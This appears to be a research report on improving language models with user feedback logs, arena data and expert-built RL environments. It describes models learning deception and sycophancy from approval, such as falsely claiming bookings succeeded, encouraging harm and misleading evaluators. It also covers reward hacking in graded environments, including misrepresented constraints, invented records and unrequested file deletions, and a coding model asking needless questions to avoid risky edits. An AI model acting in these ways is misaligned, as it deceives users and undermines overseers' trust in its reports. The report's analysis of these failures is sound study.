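DRIFT always uses the answer the user disliked as the worse answer in a preference pair. The model in training writes the better answer, given the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. After preference tuning on these pairs, the updated model writes another answer to pair with the same disliked one. With the forecasting company's logs, the 6% forecast and its explanation would be the worse answer in every round, while the better answer could change.

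After up to two rounds of training on roughly 11,000 complaints, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and the 14-billion-parameter version's rose from 55.1 to 58.3. The smaller model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but automatic judges tend to prefer longer answers. Corrected for length, the win rate rose from 39.7% to 42.7%.

Most of that corrected gain came from a brief warm-up on 491 conversations in which a user disliked an answer and then liked a revised one. The warm-up alone brought the smaller model to 42.1%. But on WildBench the warm-up added less than half a point, and the main training produced the rest of the gain. For some purposes, a few hundred well-chosen conversations may improve a model as much as thousands of ordinary complaints.

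Wang and colleagues also ran DRIFT on UltraFeedback, a dataset that uses scores from GPT-4 instead of users' reactions. On WildBench, the larger model reached 59.3, slightly better than with real complaints, and the smaller one reached 50.9, slightly worse. A developer without users' complaints could apparently have got similar results from a model's ratings, though both sets of runs may have started with the same warm-up on real conversations.

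Showing the model the complaint when it wrote its new answer also made little difference. For DRIFT, then, which answer the user disliked matters more than the reason they disliked it.

### Self-distillation from the user's next message

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the content of the user's next message more directly. Models are often good at correcting an answer once they have read the user's objection, so the researchers train the model to respond from the start more like it would if it had already seen the objection. They call this self-distillation, because the model learns from a better-informed version of itself. The method needs no stronger model, reward model or ratings.

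Let $x$ be the conversation up to and including the user's request, $o$ the user's next message and $y_i$ the $i$-th token of the answer. The method gives each token the score

$$A_i = \log p(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the answer. The first term is the log-probability of the token when the model can see both the request and the follow-up, and the second is its log-probability when it can see only the request. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

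In the researchers' example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to the question of whether water is wet. The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the model originally gave the comma after YES a probability of 0.30, and that this falls to 0.03 once it has read the complaint. The comma's score is

$$\log 0.03 - \log 0.30 = \log 0.1 \approx -2.30$$

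If the probability of YES rises from 0.60 to 0.90, its score is about +0.41. Training therefore makes the model more likely to output YES and less likely to continue. A thumbs-down would have applied to the whole answer, including the part that was right. If the user changes the subject instead of complaining, the two probabilities are usually almost the same, and the model learns very little from the message.

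The researchers trained on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contained about 50,000 follow-ups. For Qwen3-4B, the results can be compared with those from simply copying the answers in WildFeedback:

| Test | Before training | After copying the answers | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 37.9 | 18.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (instructions that software can check) | 81.9 | 73.2 | 83.2 |
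| ArenaHard, mathematics and coding | 9.0 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 58.1 | 51.2 | 58.0 |

The larger Qwen3-8B improved on all of these tests, though its gain on AlpacaEval was smaller, from 49.3% to 51.9%. Two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gained about one point each on AlpacaEval. The team also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat. That version reached 50.7% on AlpacaEval, but its mathematics and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Unsorted logs are usable, but selecting conversations that contain feedback gives better results.

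Self-distillation provides no way to check whether the user is right. If the analyst objects to the 6% forecast and the model changes its answer in response, training will make the model less likely to give that forecast, even if it was the better one. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users could deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour through their feedback.

### Can users tell a model something it doesn't know?

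In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend challenged the negative results of Liu and colleagues in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that feedback helps but automatic judges don't detect the improvement.

They first planted errors in good answers, such as reversing cause and effect or removing a safeguard from a database command. They asked a model to improve each answer, with or without feedback describing how to fix the error. Gemini 3 Flash corrected 86.3% of the errors on its own and 95.6% with feedback. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, it resolved the user's complaint 70% of the time without seeing it and 89% of the time after seeing it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 26% to 53%.

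The researchers then took the real cases in which only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which version was better. It chose the corrected version in only 34% of these cases for Gemini 3 Flash's answers and 54% for Qwen's, and otherwise preferred the uncorrected version or called a tie. A further analysis suggested the judge gives too much weight to style. Liu and colleagues relied on automatic judges throughout, so they may have underestimated the value of complaints.

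This is a serious objection, but it doesn't overturn the negative finding. In the real conversations, a new answer succeeded if it addressed the complaint, and only one of the two versions was given the complaint. The automatic test of success also agreed only weakly with a human annotator on this data, although it agreed well on the planted errors. Most importantly, Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model, and a complaint can help fix one answer without improving the model's later answers.

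Many complaints are too personal to generalise, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and only later says that it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out such cases, and it classified only 48% of the real feedback as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into training. Its method splits each follow-up into corrections that any good answer would need, preferences that suit only some situations, and material the model should not learn from. One small add-on to the model learns the corrections, and another learns when to apply a preference and when to leave an answer alone. Qwen3-8B sorted 15,000 examples from WildChat and classed 19% of the pieces as corrections, 43% as preferences and 38% as unusable.

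With this method, the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, while its MMLU-Pro score fell by 0.1. This suggests that users supply useful information, but the gain is modest even after careful sorting.

Li and colleagues also compared real users with simulated ones, which many researchers use because they are cheap. Simulated users gave fully usable feedback on 97% of tasks, while real users did so on 50%. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overstate how much a company could learn from its own logs.

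Even simulated logs can make a model worse if a developer uses them carelessly. In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) turned simulated feedback into preference pairs and trained the 14-billion-parameter phi-4 on them in the ordinary way. Its score on tasks with long inputs and short outputs dropped from 46.5 to 32.6. Their own method groups similar logs, trains the model to answer directly only from groups that pass a check, and uses the rest to train a separate critic that suggests revisions. This raised the score to 52.6.

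### Training on Chatbot Arena data

Chatbot Arena shows what a developer can gain by seeing the questions that people will later use to judge its model. A company that connects its model to the arena through its own API receives every prompt sent to that model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimates that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the arena's data. According to the paper's conference version, the top two providers received about 20% each.

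To measure the value of this data, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. Arena data made up none of the training examples for one copy, 30% for another and 70% for the last. The rest of the set-up, including the total amount of training, was the same. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts, with GPT-4o judging the answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate was 23.5% without arena data, 42.7% with 30% arena data and 49.9% with 70%, a relative gain of 112% from the lowest to the highest.

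The gain did not carry over to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The copy without arena data scored 66.5%, and the others scored 64.4% and 65.9%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* concludes that the benefit was highly specific to the arena. Repeated prompts may partly explain this, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the arena's operator LMArena, disputes the 112% figure. It objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an automatic judge, so the experiment did not show a gain on the live arena, where people vote. This is correct, although the researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely match the arena's. A single knowledge test also does not show whether the model became better at other kinds of conversation.

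The result still matters for assistants. If analysts ask the forecasting company similar questions every month, a provider that trained on last month's questions might do noticeably better on this month's without becoming a better forecaster in general. The provider might not need to train on the questions directly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that a developer can use such data to decide how much weight to give its other training sources, or as a template for artificial examples.

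### Small models, old logs and missing comparisons

The models trained in these experiments had 4 to 14 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether larger ones would gain more or less. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for users to correct. In the tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, feedback helped Gemini 3 Flash less than it helped Qwen3-8B. But a stronger model may understand complaints better. Self-distillation improved Qwen3-8B on every test in the table above, while Qwen3-4B got worse at mathematics and coding.

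A provider's logs are also better than the public ones. WildChat contains complaints about old versions of ChatGPT, while a provider can see what people dislike about the model it is about to improve. The provider can then retrain the model, release the new version and collect fresh reactions, as Cursor did with Composer. Providers also have far more data. Most of these experiments used 10,000 to 20,000 conversations, and nobody has shown publicly whether the gains would keep growing with a hundred million.

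Providers have published little about how much their own users' data improves their general models. One exception is *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han et al., 2025), which describes how Meta trained its assistant with a reward model built on users' "Love" reactions. In live tests, the new version received about 28% more of these reactions than a baseline. This shows that the training increased the reactions it targeted, but not that the assistant's answers became more accurate.

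The benchmarks in the experiments with public logs cover chat, instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and code. A model can improve on all of them without becoming better calibrated, so we can't use them to judge whether training on the analyst's change from 6% to 3% would improve its forecasts.

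## Does user approval teach good judgement?

Approval teaches a model to do well at whatever users can judge when they rate an answer. They can usually tell whether an answer is clear and on topic, but they can't tell whether a forecast is accurate, because the event hasn't happened yet. The experiments so far suggest that a model trained heavily on approval becomes more agreeable and convincing, and sometimes less accurate. Training on actual outcomes works better, although it has its own problems.

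### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

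The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but it did not report how much each change contributed.

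OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how new this use of ratings was. The earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions thumbs ratings as something the company already used to teach its models, and blames the update on too much attention to "short-term feedback". The later one describes the thumbs reward as an addition. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, took the thumbs reward to be the first of its kind. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, he called including thumbs-up data at all "risky".

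OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version in a live comparison and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". The live comparison was a poor check because such comparisons count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had just added those ratings to the training, so the model should have been expected to do well.

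By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, to let behaviour problems block a launch, and to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It did not promise in either account to stop training on ratings.

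### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers had warned about this the year before. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that already had safety training. Another model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on those labels, collected new conversations with the updated version and repeated the cycle. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in 28 scenarios, which fell into four groups:

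- In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage users to drink, gamble or steal if they wanted to.
- When users asked it to book a trip or a table and the booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of it.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

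These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy conversations, they appeared even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful answers. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else.

Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety data into the training set did little, even when it made up 75% of the examples. Having another model filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking scenarios the trained model stopped lying about its success and instead steered users away from booking. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, so a provider relying on them could have missed the problem.

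All the users in the experiment were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. The experiment therefore shows what effects training on exploitable approval can have, but not how often they would occur in a real product. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) found that repeated self-distillation can make a model less safe even when the simulated users are friendly and praise its refusals.

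### Real users' reactions

Meta's training on "Love" reactions is the best public evidence from a live product. Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages received one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined the reward for these reactions with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the assistant, using at least a million prompts for each.

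| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on expert annotators' preferences, so users and experts wanted different things. Users often leave a heart, or Love reaction, at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the assistant learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which would be a problem for a forecasting assistant because it often needs to ask what would count as the event happening. The reward model for Love reactions was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

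Training on approval can also make a model's mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people had three to ten minutes to judge answers to difficult reading questions and programming tasks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming tasks. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more likely to want to use it again. They also became surer that they were in the right.

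### How far is approval to blame?

Two papers from late 2026 challenge the idea that people's preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a collection from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in a collection designed to capture diverse values. Often the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate.

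The exceptions are worrying for decision support. When Arena users made moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, the difference grew to 23.4 points. It was also larger on high-stakes questions (16.3 points) than on low-stakes ones (7.8 points). Arena voters are ordinary users rating answers to their own questions, so they resemble a product's customers more closely than paid annotators do.

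Even a slight preference can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that, to a first approximation, training makes a model more sycophantic if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than the others. Suppose people prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. Under the standard formula for reward models, its reward is higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. If nothing else affects the reward, RL with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model multiplies the odds of agreeing by

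$$e^{0.2/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that agreed half the time would end up agreeing about 88% of the time. Other rewards would normally hold this back, as OpenAI's main reward had done before the April update.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) presents the other challenge. It tested three openly documented models after each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This is good evidence that sycophancy has other sources, but weaker evidence that training on users' ratings is safe, because many of the preference pairs for one of the three models, Olmo 3, were not based on human ratings. Removing human ratings is not a complete solution either, since Olmo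 3's rate of agreement with users' stated opinions rose from 81.8% after preference tuning to 93.5% after the final stage, which used verifiable rewards.

A developer can subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, and Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing. But users are sometimes right, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing a user's influence can make a model less reliable if the model also stops responding to good evidence. For example, if our analyst points out that the secession petition has too few signatures, the model should lower its forecast.

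### Rating advice before and after the outcome

The clearest comparison of approval and outcomes involves shopping advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one version of an 8-billion-parameter model on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the buyer had seen a simulated result of the purchase. A larger model played the buyer during training. A buyer who rates the advice immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The assistant can influence that guess by exaggerating, but it can't influence the simulated result, which doesn't depend on what it told the buyer.

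The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about features they couldn't see. They rated the assistant once after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. The researchers also scored each decision −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on the price.

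| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People initially liked the two assistants about equally, but on average those advised by the approval-trained one would have done better to buy nothing. Their first ratings had no significant correlation with the quality of their decisions. The outcome-trained assistant also improved outside shopping, with an average score of 0.50 on tests for made-up facts, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 for the approval-trained one. The model was small and the task artificial, but the results suggest that outcome data from a narrow advice product could make a general model more honest.

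Forecasting has the same problem, and the outcomes take longer to arrive. Suppose an analyst uses the forecasting assistant on 100 planned mergers and thinks each has an 85% chance of going through, but only 60 will. One version of the assistant forecasts 60% for every merger and the other forecasts 90%. If the analyst starts from five stars and takes off one for every ten percentage points of disagreement, the 90% version gets the higher rating, even though 60% matches the actual rate.

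| | Forecast of 60% | Forecast of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's rating before the outcome | 2.5 stars | 4.5 stars |
| Times it was closer to what happened | 40 | 60 |
| Average squared error (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The perfectly calibrated version gets a much lower rating. Waiting for the outcome does not help if the analyst then votes for whichever forecast came closer, because the overconfident one wins 60 votes to 40. The company has to use a score that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, such as squared error, and average it over many questions.

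Real analysts may be less easily impressed than the one in the example. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several styles of AI advice on whether claims were true and found that people did not prefer an "Oracle" style to more contemplative ones. But that finding is about caution, and the analyst in the example marks down disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that assistants already adapt to users when given information about them. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, without any further training.

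### Outcomes, corrections and kept edits

People who want to use assistants' data to improve general models can reply that these products record much more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They also record outcomes, such as whether a merger goes through. Flattery cannot change these, so they are the best protection against it, provided the company waits for the right ones. In the scenarios by Williams and colleagues where users tried something harmful, the users enjoyed it at first and rated the assistant well. An investment adviser judged after one good month could similarly learn to give advice that does well at first and harms the client later.

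Flattery is less likely to distort expert corrections than ratings, because corrections contain something a developer can check, such as the number of signatures on a petition. Corrections are also hard to replace with a model's own judgement. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as a judge, it identified the properly corrected answer 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, but only 72.2% of the time for errors it could fix only with feedback. Expert corrections may therefore be most valuable for errors the model can't fix by itself. But corrections can be wrong, as they would be if the analyst in the example changed every forecast from 60% to 85%.

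When a programmer keeps an assistant's edit, that is good evidence that the edit works, because programmers tend to notice broken code. Even in programming, though, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking needless questions. An analyst's decision to leave a forecast unchanged is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the analyst found the forecast acceptable.

Approval data from a forecasting assistant would probably make a general model a better adviser in some ways, but also more persuasive. It would learn to answer the question asked and to present evidence in a form analysts can use. But its probabilities would probably drift towards what analysts already believe, and it would defend those probabilities more convincingly. I would expect the drift and added persuasiveness to outweigh the better advice if ratings were the main reward, and the reverse if ratings were a small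 part of a reward based mostly on outcomes. Unfortunately, providers can get ratings more easily than outcome data, which usually stays with the product maker.

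## How is professional work turned into training environments?

Model developers pay lawyers, bankers and other professionals to recreate their work inside simulated offices, where models practise it through RL. Developers can teach models professional skills this way without logs from AI assistants, although some tasks are based on contractors' old files or on what users do. Companies that sell training environments report that the training also improves models at other kinds of work, but researchers at Meta found that it can make models worse.

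### One legal task, from scenario to rubric

Mercor recruits professionals to produce training material for AI developers. In the Sequoia Capital talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, gives the example of a task in which the model has to work out one oil company's maximum liability under an oil and petroleum act and compare it with another's. The task comes from a series covering investment banking, consulting and corporate law, which *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

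Lawyers from large firms first write a scenario based on a real project. They outline its data room, the documents a legal team works from, and AI models help fill it. For the series, teams of professionals also acted out each project for five to ten days, with one person playing the client. They emailed each other, did research and wrote the memos and spreadsheets a client would expect. The legal projects averaged 161 files each, so the model has to find the few that matter.

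The files are in working copies of office software, including mail, chat, a calendar, documents and spreadsheets. The model uses this software through 63 tools, such as one that searches a PDF. Mercor turns web search off to keep results reproducible.

The experts then write the instruction. They try drafts on leading models and revise them until the task is hard enough. They also write a reference answer and a rubric, which is a list of statements that a grader can mark true or false. A rubric for the oil task might have four statements: the answer gives the right limit for the first company, gives the right limit for the second, states which is higher, and mentions an exemption buried in one of the emails. An attempt passes only if all four are true.

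Another AI model marks the work. Vidgen and colleagues compared its marks with those of human experts on 747 criteria and found that they agreed on 98.5%. Experts who had not worked on the tasks did a fifth of them from scratch to check that each was possible and that the rubric was fair. They found a minor problem in one task out of ten.

### How attempts become a learning signal

Suppose the model attempts the oil task eight times, passes twice and fails six times. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

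$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its normalised score. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success therefore gets $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$.

Training makes everything the model did in the two successful attempts more likely and everything it did in the six failures less likely. The method cannot isolate the steps that mattered, so if the model opened an irrelevant spreadsheet in a successful attempt, that becomes more likely too. Such accidents average out only over many tasks.

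If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the training signal depends on the variance of the scores. If the model passes a task with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the model passes half the time.

Developers still buy much harder tasks than that. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 3%, eight attempts would all fail 78% of the time, but 64 attempts would include at least one success 86% of the time. Hard tasks are therefore usable but need more computing power. They also get easier as the model improves, and one suggestion was to drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

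Partial credit also helps with hard tasks. Suppose all eight attempts fail, but half of them satisfy two of the four criteria and the other half satisfy one. Scoring them by the share of criteria satisfied gives 0.5 and 0.25, which normalise to +1 and −1. The model can learn from this group even though it never completed the task.

The formula also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If the model can't do a task at all and the grader wrongly passes one of its eight attempts, that attempt gets +2.65, more than either of the real successes above. Mercor's AI judge wrongly passed 1.3% of the criteria that experts had marked as failed. If such errors were random, about one in ten groups of eight attempts at an impossible task with a single criterion would contain a false success. Nearly a fifth of the tasks in the series have only one criterion.

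### Closing the loopholes

Grading errors aren't random, because training leads a model towards the ones that raise its score. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. In coding tasks, for example, a model may find a later version of the project that already contains the fix. In the oil task, it might list several possible liability figures and leave the judge to find the right one, unless the rubric demands a single answer.

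Mercor looks for such loopholes by running ten attempts with the model it is trying to improve. Software and human reviewers then check that the scores match the quality of the work. One of the founders whom Barber and Denain interviewed said this kind of checking takes "many many iterations".

A grader that checks only the result can also reward bad conduct. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer-support desk built at Uber. When the agent was rewarded only for outcomes, it misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of the episodes that earned a positive reward, and it made something up in about 3.8% of episodes. The team added checks that compare the number of records before and after each attempt, to catch an agent that creates false ones, and checks that compare the agent's factual claims with what its tools returned. The paper gives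 few details of how the team arrived at the 40% figure, so it is better treated as a warning than as an estimate for other environments.

The same weakness could affect legal tasks. A model that invented a precedent to reach the right liability figure would pass a rubric that checked only the figure. In Vidgen and colleagues' tests, agents also deleted files in 36 of 30,720 attempts, although no task called for it. Such deletions were rare, but a rubric that checked only the answer would not discourage them.

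### What tasks cost

An employee of an environment start-up told Barber and Denain that customers want environments for training perhaps 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks. The main growth area was enterprise workflows, such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records. Scale AI, an older data supplier, says nearly half of its new training-data projects involve RL environments.

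| What the developer buys | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task, across the market | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task from Mercor | $50 to $10,000 | Sequoia Capital |
| Exclusive use | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | Barber and Denain |

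The website price comes from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), which also reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of sites to train its ChatGPT Agent.

Labour accounts for much of the price of a task. In Foody's example, an expert spends ten hours on a task at $150 an hour, which costs Mercor $1,500 before it adds a margin. OpenAI gives companies free tokens worth 3.6 cents for each forecasting question they share on GPT-5.6 Sol. For the price of one task, a developer could in principle collect about 5,600 to 56,000 of these questions. The comparison is rough because shared questions come without a grader.

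A bad task also wastes the computing power a developer uses to train on it. Mechanize, a start-up that builds software-engineering tasks, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task they train on. Mercor spent less in its own experiment, about $500,000 on computing to train a model on 1,800 tasks, or roughly $280 per task. At $2,000 each, the tasks themselves would have cost $3.6 million.

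### Suppliers and buyers in late 2026

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 start-ups selling environments in January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Larger firms such as Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake AI and Turing started out supplying people or human-labelled data and now sell environments too. Their advantage is that they can staff a big project quickly.

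The best recent figures are for Mercor, which took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. They come from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarised in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of that revenue, or $559 million, came from companies that develop general models, though some of this money paid for ratings and other data. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors.

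Foody said in his talk that some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, those tasks would cost one developer $100 million a month. Mercor's revenue in June was running at $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month. Two such customers would have spent more than that, so the average price in these bulk orders is probably well below $2,000.

In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds copies of business software. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, as Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

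Total spending on environments by model developers is harder to establish. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Whether it did so is not public. Even that amount would be small compared with the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies, partly to keep prices down, while OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. OpenAI has also been building its own team. Doing the work in-house saves the supplier's margin and keeps a developer's training priorities secret, since suppliers learn what each customer is trying to improve. To protect that secrecy, several of Meta's competitors largely stopped using Scale AI when Meta absorbed most of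 it. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in spring 2026, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

### Experts' memories and old files

Hired experts produced most of the work in Mercor's published series. The 256 contributors averaged nearly 13 years of experience. They drew on projects they remembered, but 22 of the 33 finished projects involve only fictional companies.

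OpenAI has also asked contractors for original files from their jobs. Three articles from early 2026 report on the same investigation by Wired, which obtained records from OpenAI and Handshake AI. According to the news site Storyboard18, the companies wanted contractors to upload documents, presentations, spreadsheets and code from past and current jobs, rather than summaries. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* adds that contractors were to include the original request along with the finished work.

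The articles differ on what the files were for. El.kz's *OpenAI is asking contractors to upload work from past jobs* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to evaluate its next models and set a human baseline for comparison. The other two also mention training. The evaluation-only account is safer, since all three articles depend on the same records and none establishes that a particular file entered a training set. But files collected for evaluation may later be used for training, because a developer could use the real request as the instruction and the finished work as the reference answer, and would only have to add a rubric and the surrounding files.

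The person uploading a file often doesn't own it. In many countries, an employer usually owns what its staff write on the job, and a client may own it or have a right to keep it confidential. OpenAI told contractors to remove private and proprietary information and offered them a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for this. Legal experts quoted in the coverage saw serious risks in letting contractors decide what was confidential.

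Rewriting a project from memory, as Mercor's lawyers do, reduces the copyright problem because copyright generally protects a document's wording, not its ideas. A duty of confidentiality can cover the ideas too, so a lawyer who invents new company names but keeps an unusual deal structure may still be disclosing the client's confidential information.

Developers also need to know that an expert did the work. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several of OpenAI's contractors were fired for using AI to do theirs. Mercor allows experts to use AI to fill a data room, but Foody argues that people have to write the tasks and rubrics. He says a model asked to list its own mistakes might get half of the criteria wrong, which is too many to train on.

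### Product companies and their users

The makers of professional software know how people use it, so they are natural partners for an AI developer. Barber and Denain cite Anthropic's work with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's work with Shopify and Stripe. They think these partners probably help build environments or tasks, but the details are private. Google owns its office software and can see how hundreds of millions of people use it. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel thought internal politics was a bigger obstacle to training Gemini on that behaviour than technology was.

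User data can supply tasks directly, as it has for Cursor, and it can also show task writers what users want. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that people are reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of the prompts contain sensitive personal information. Someone who has read thousands of real requests can write much more realistic tasks, though reading prompts is not the same as building environments from them.

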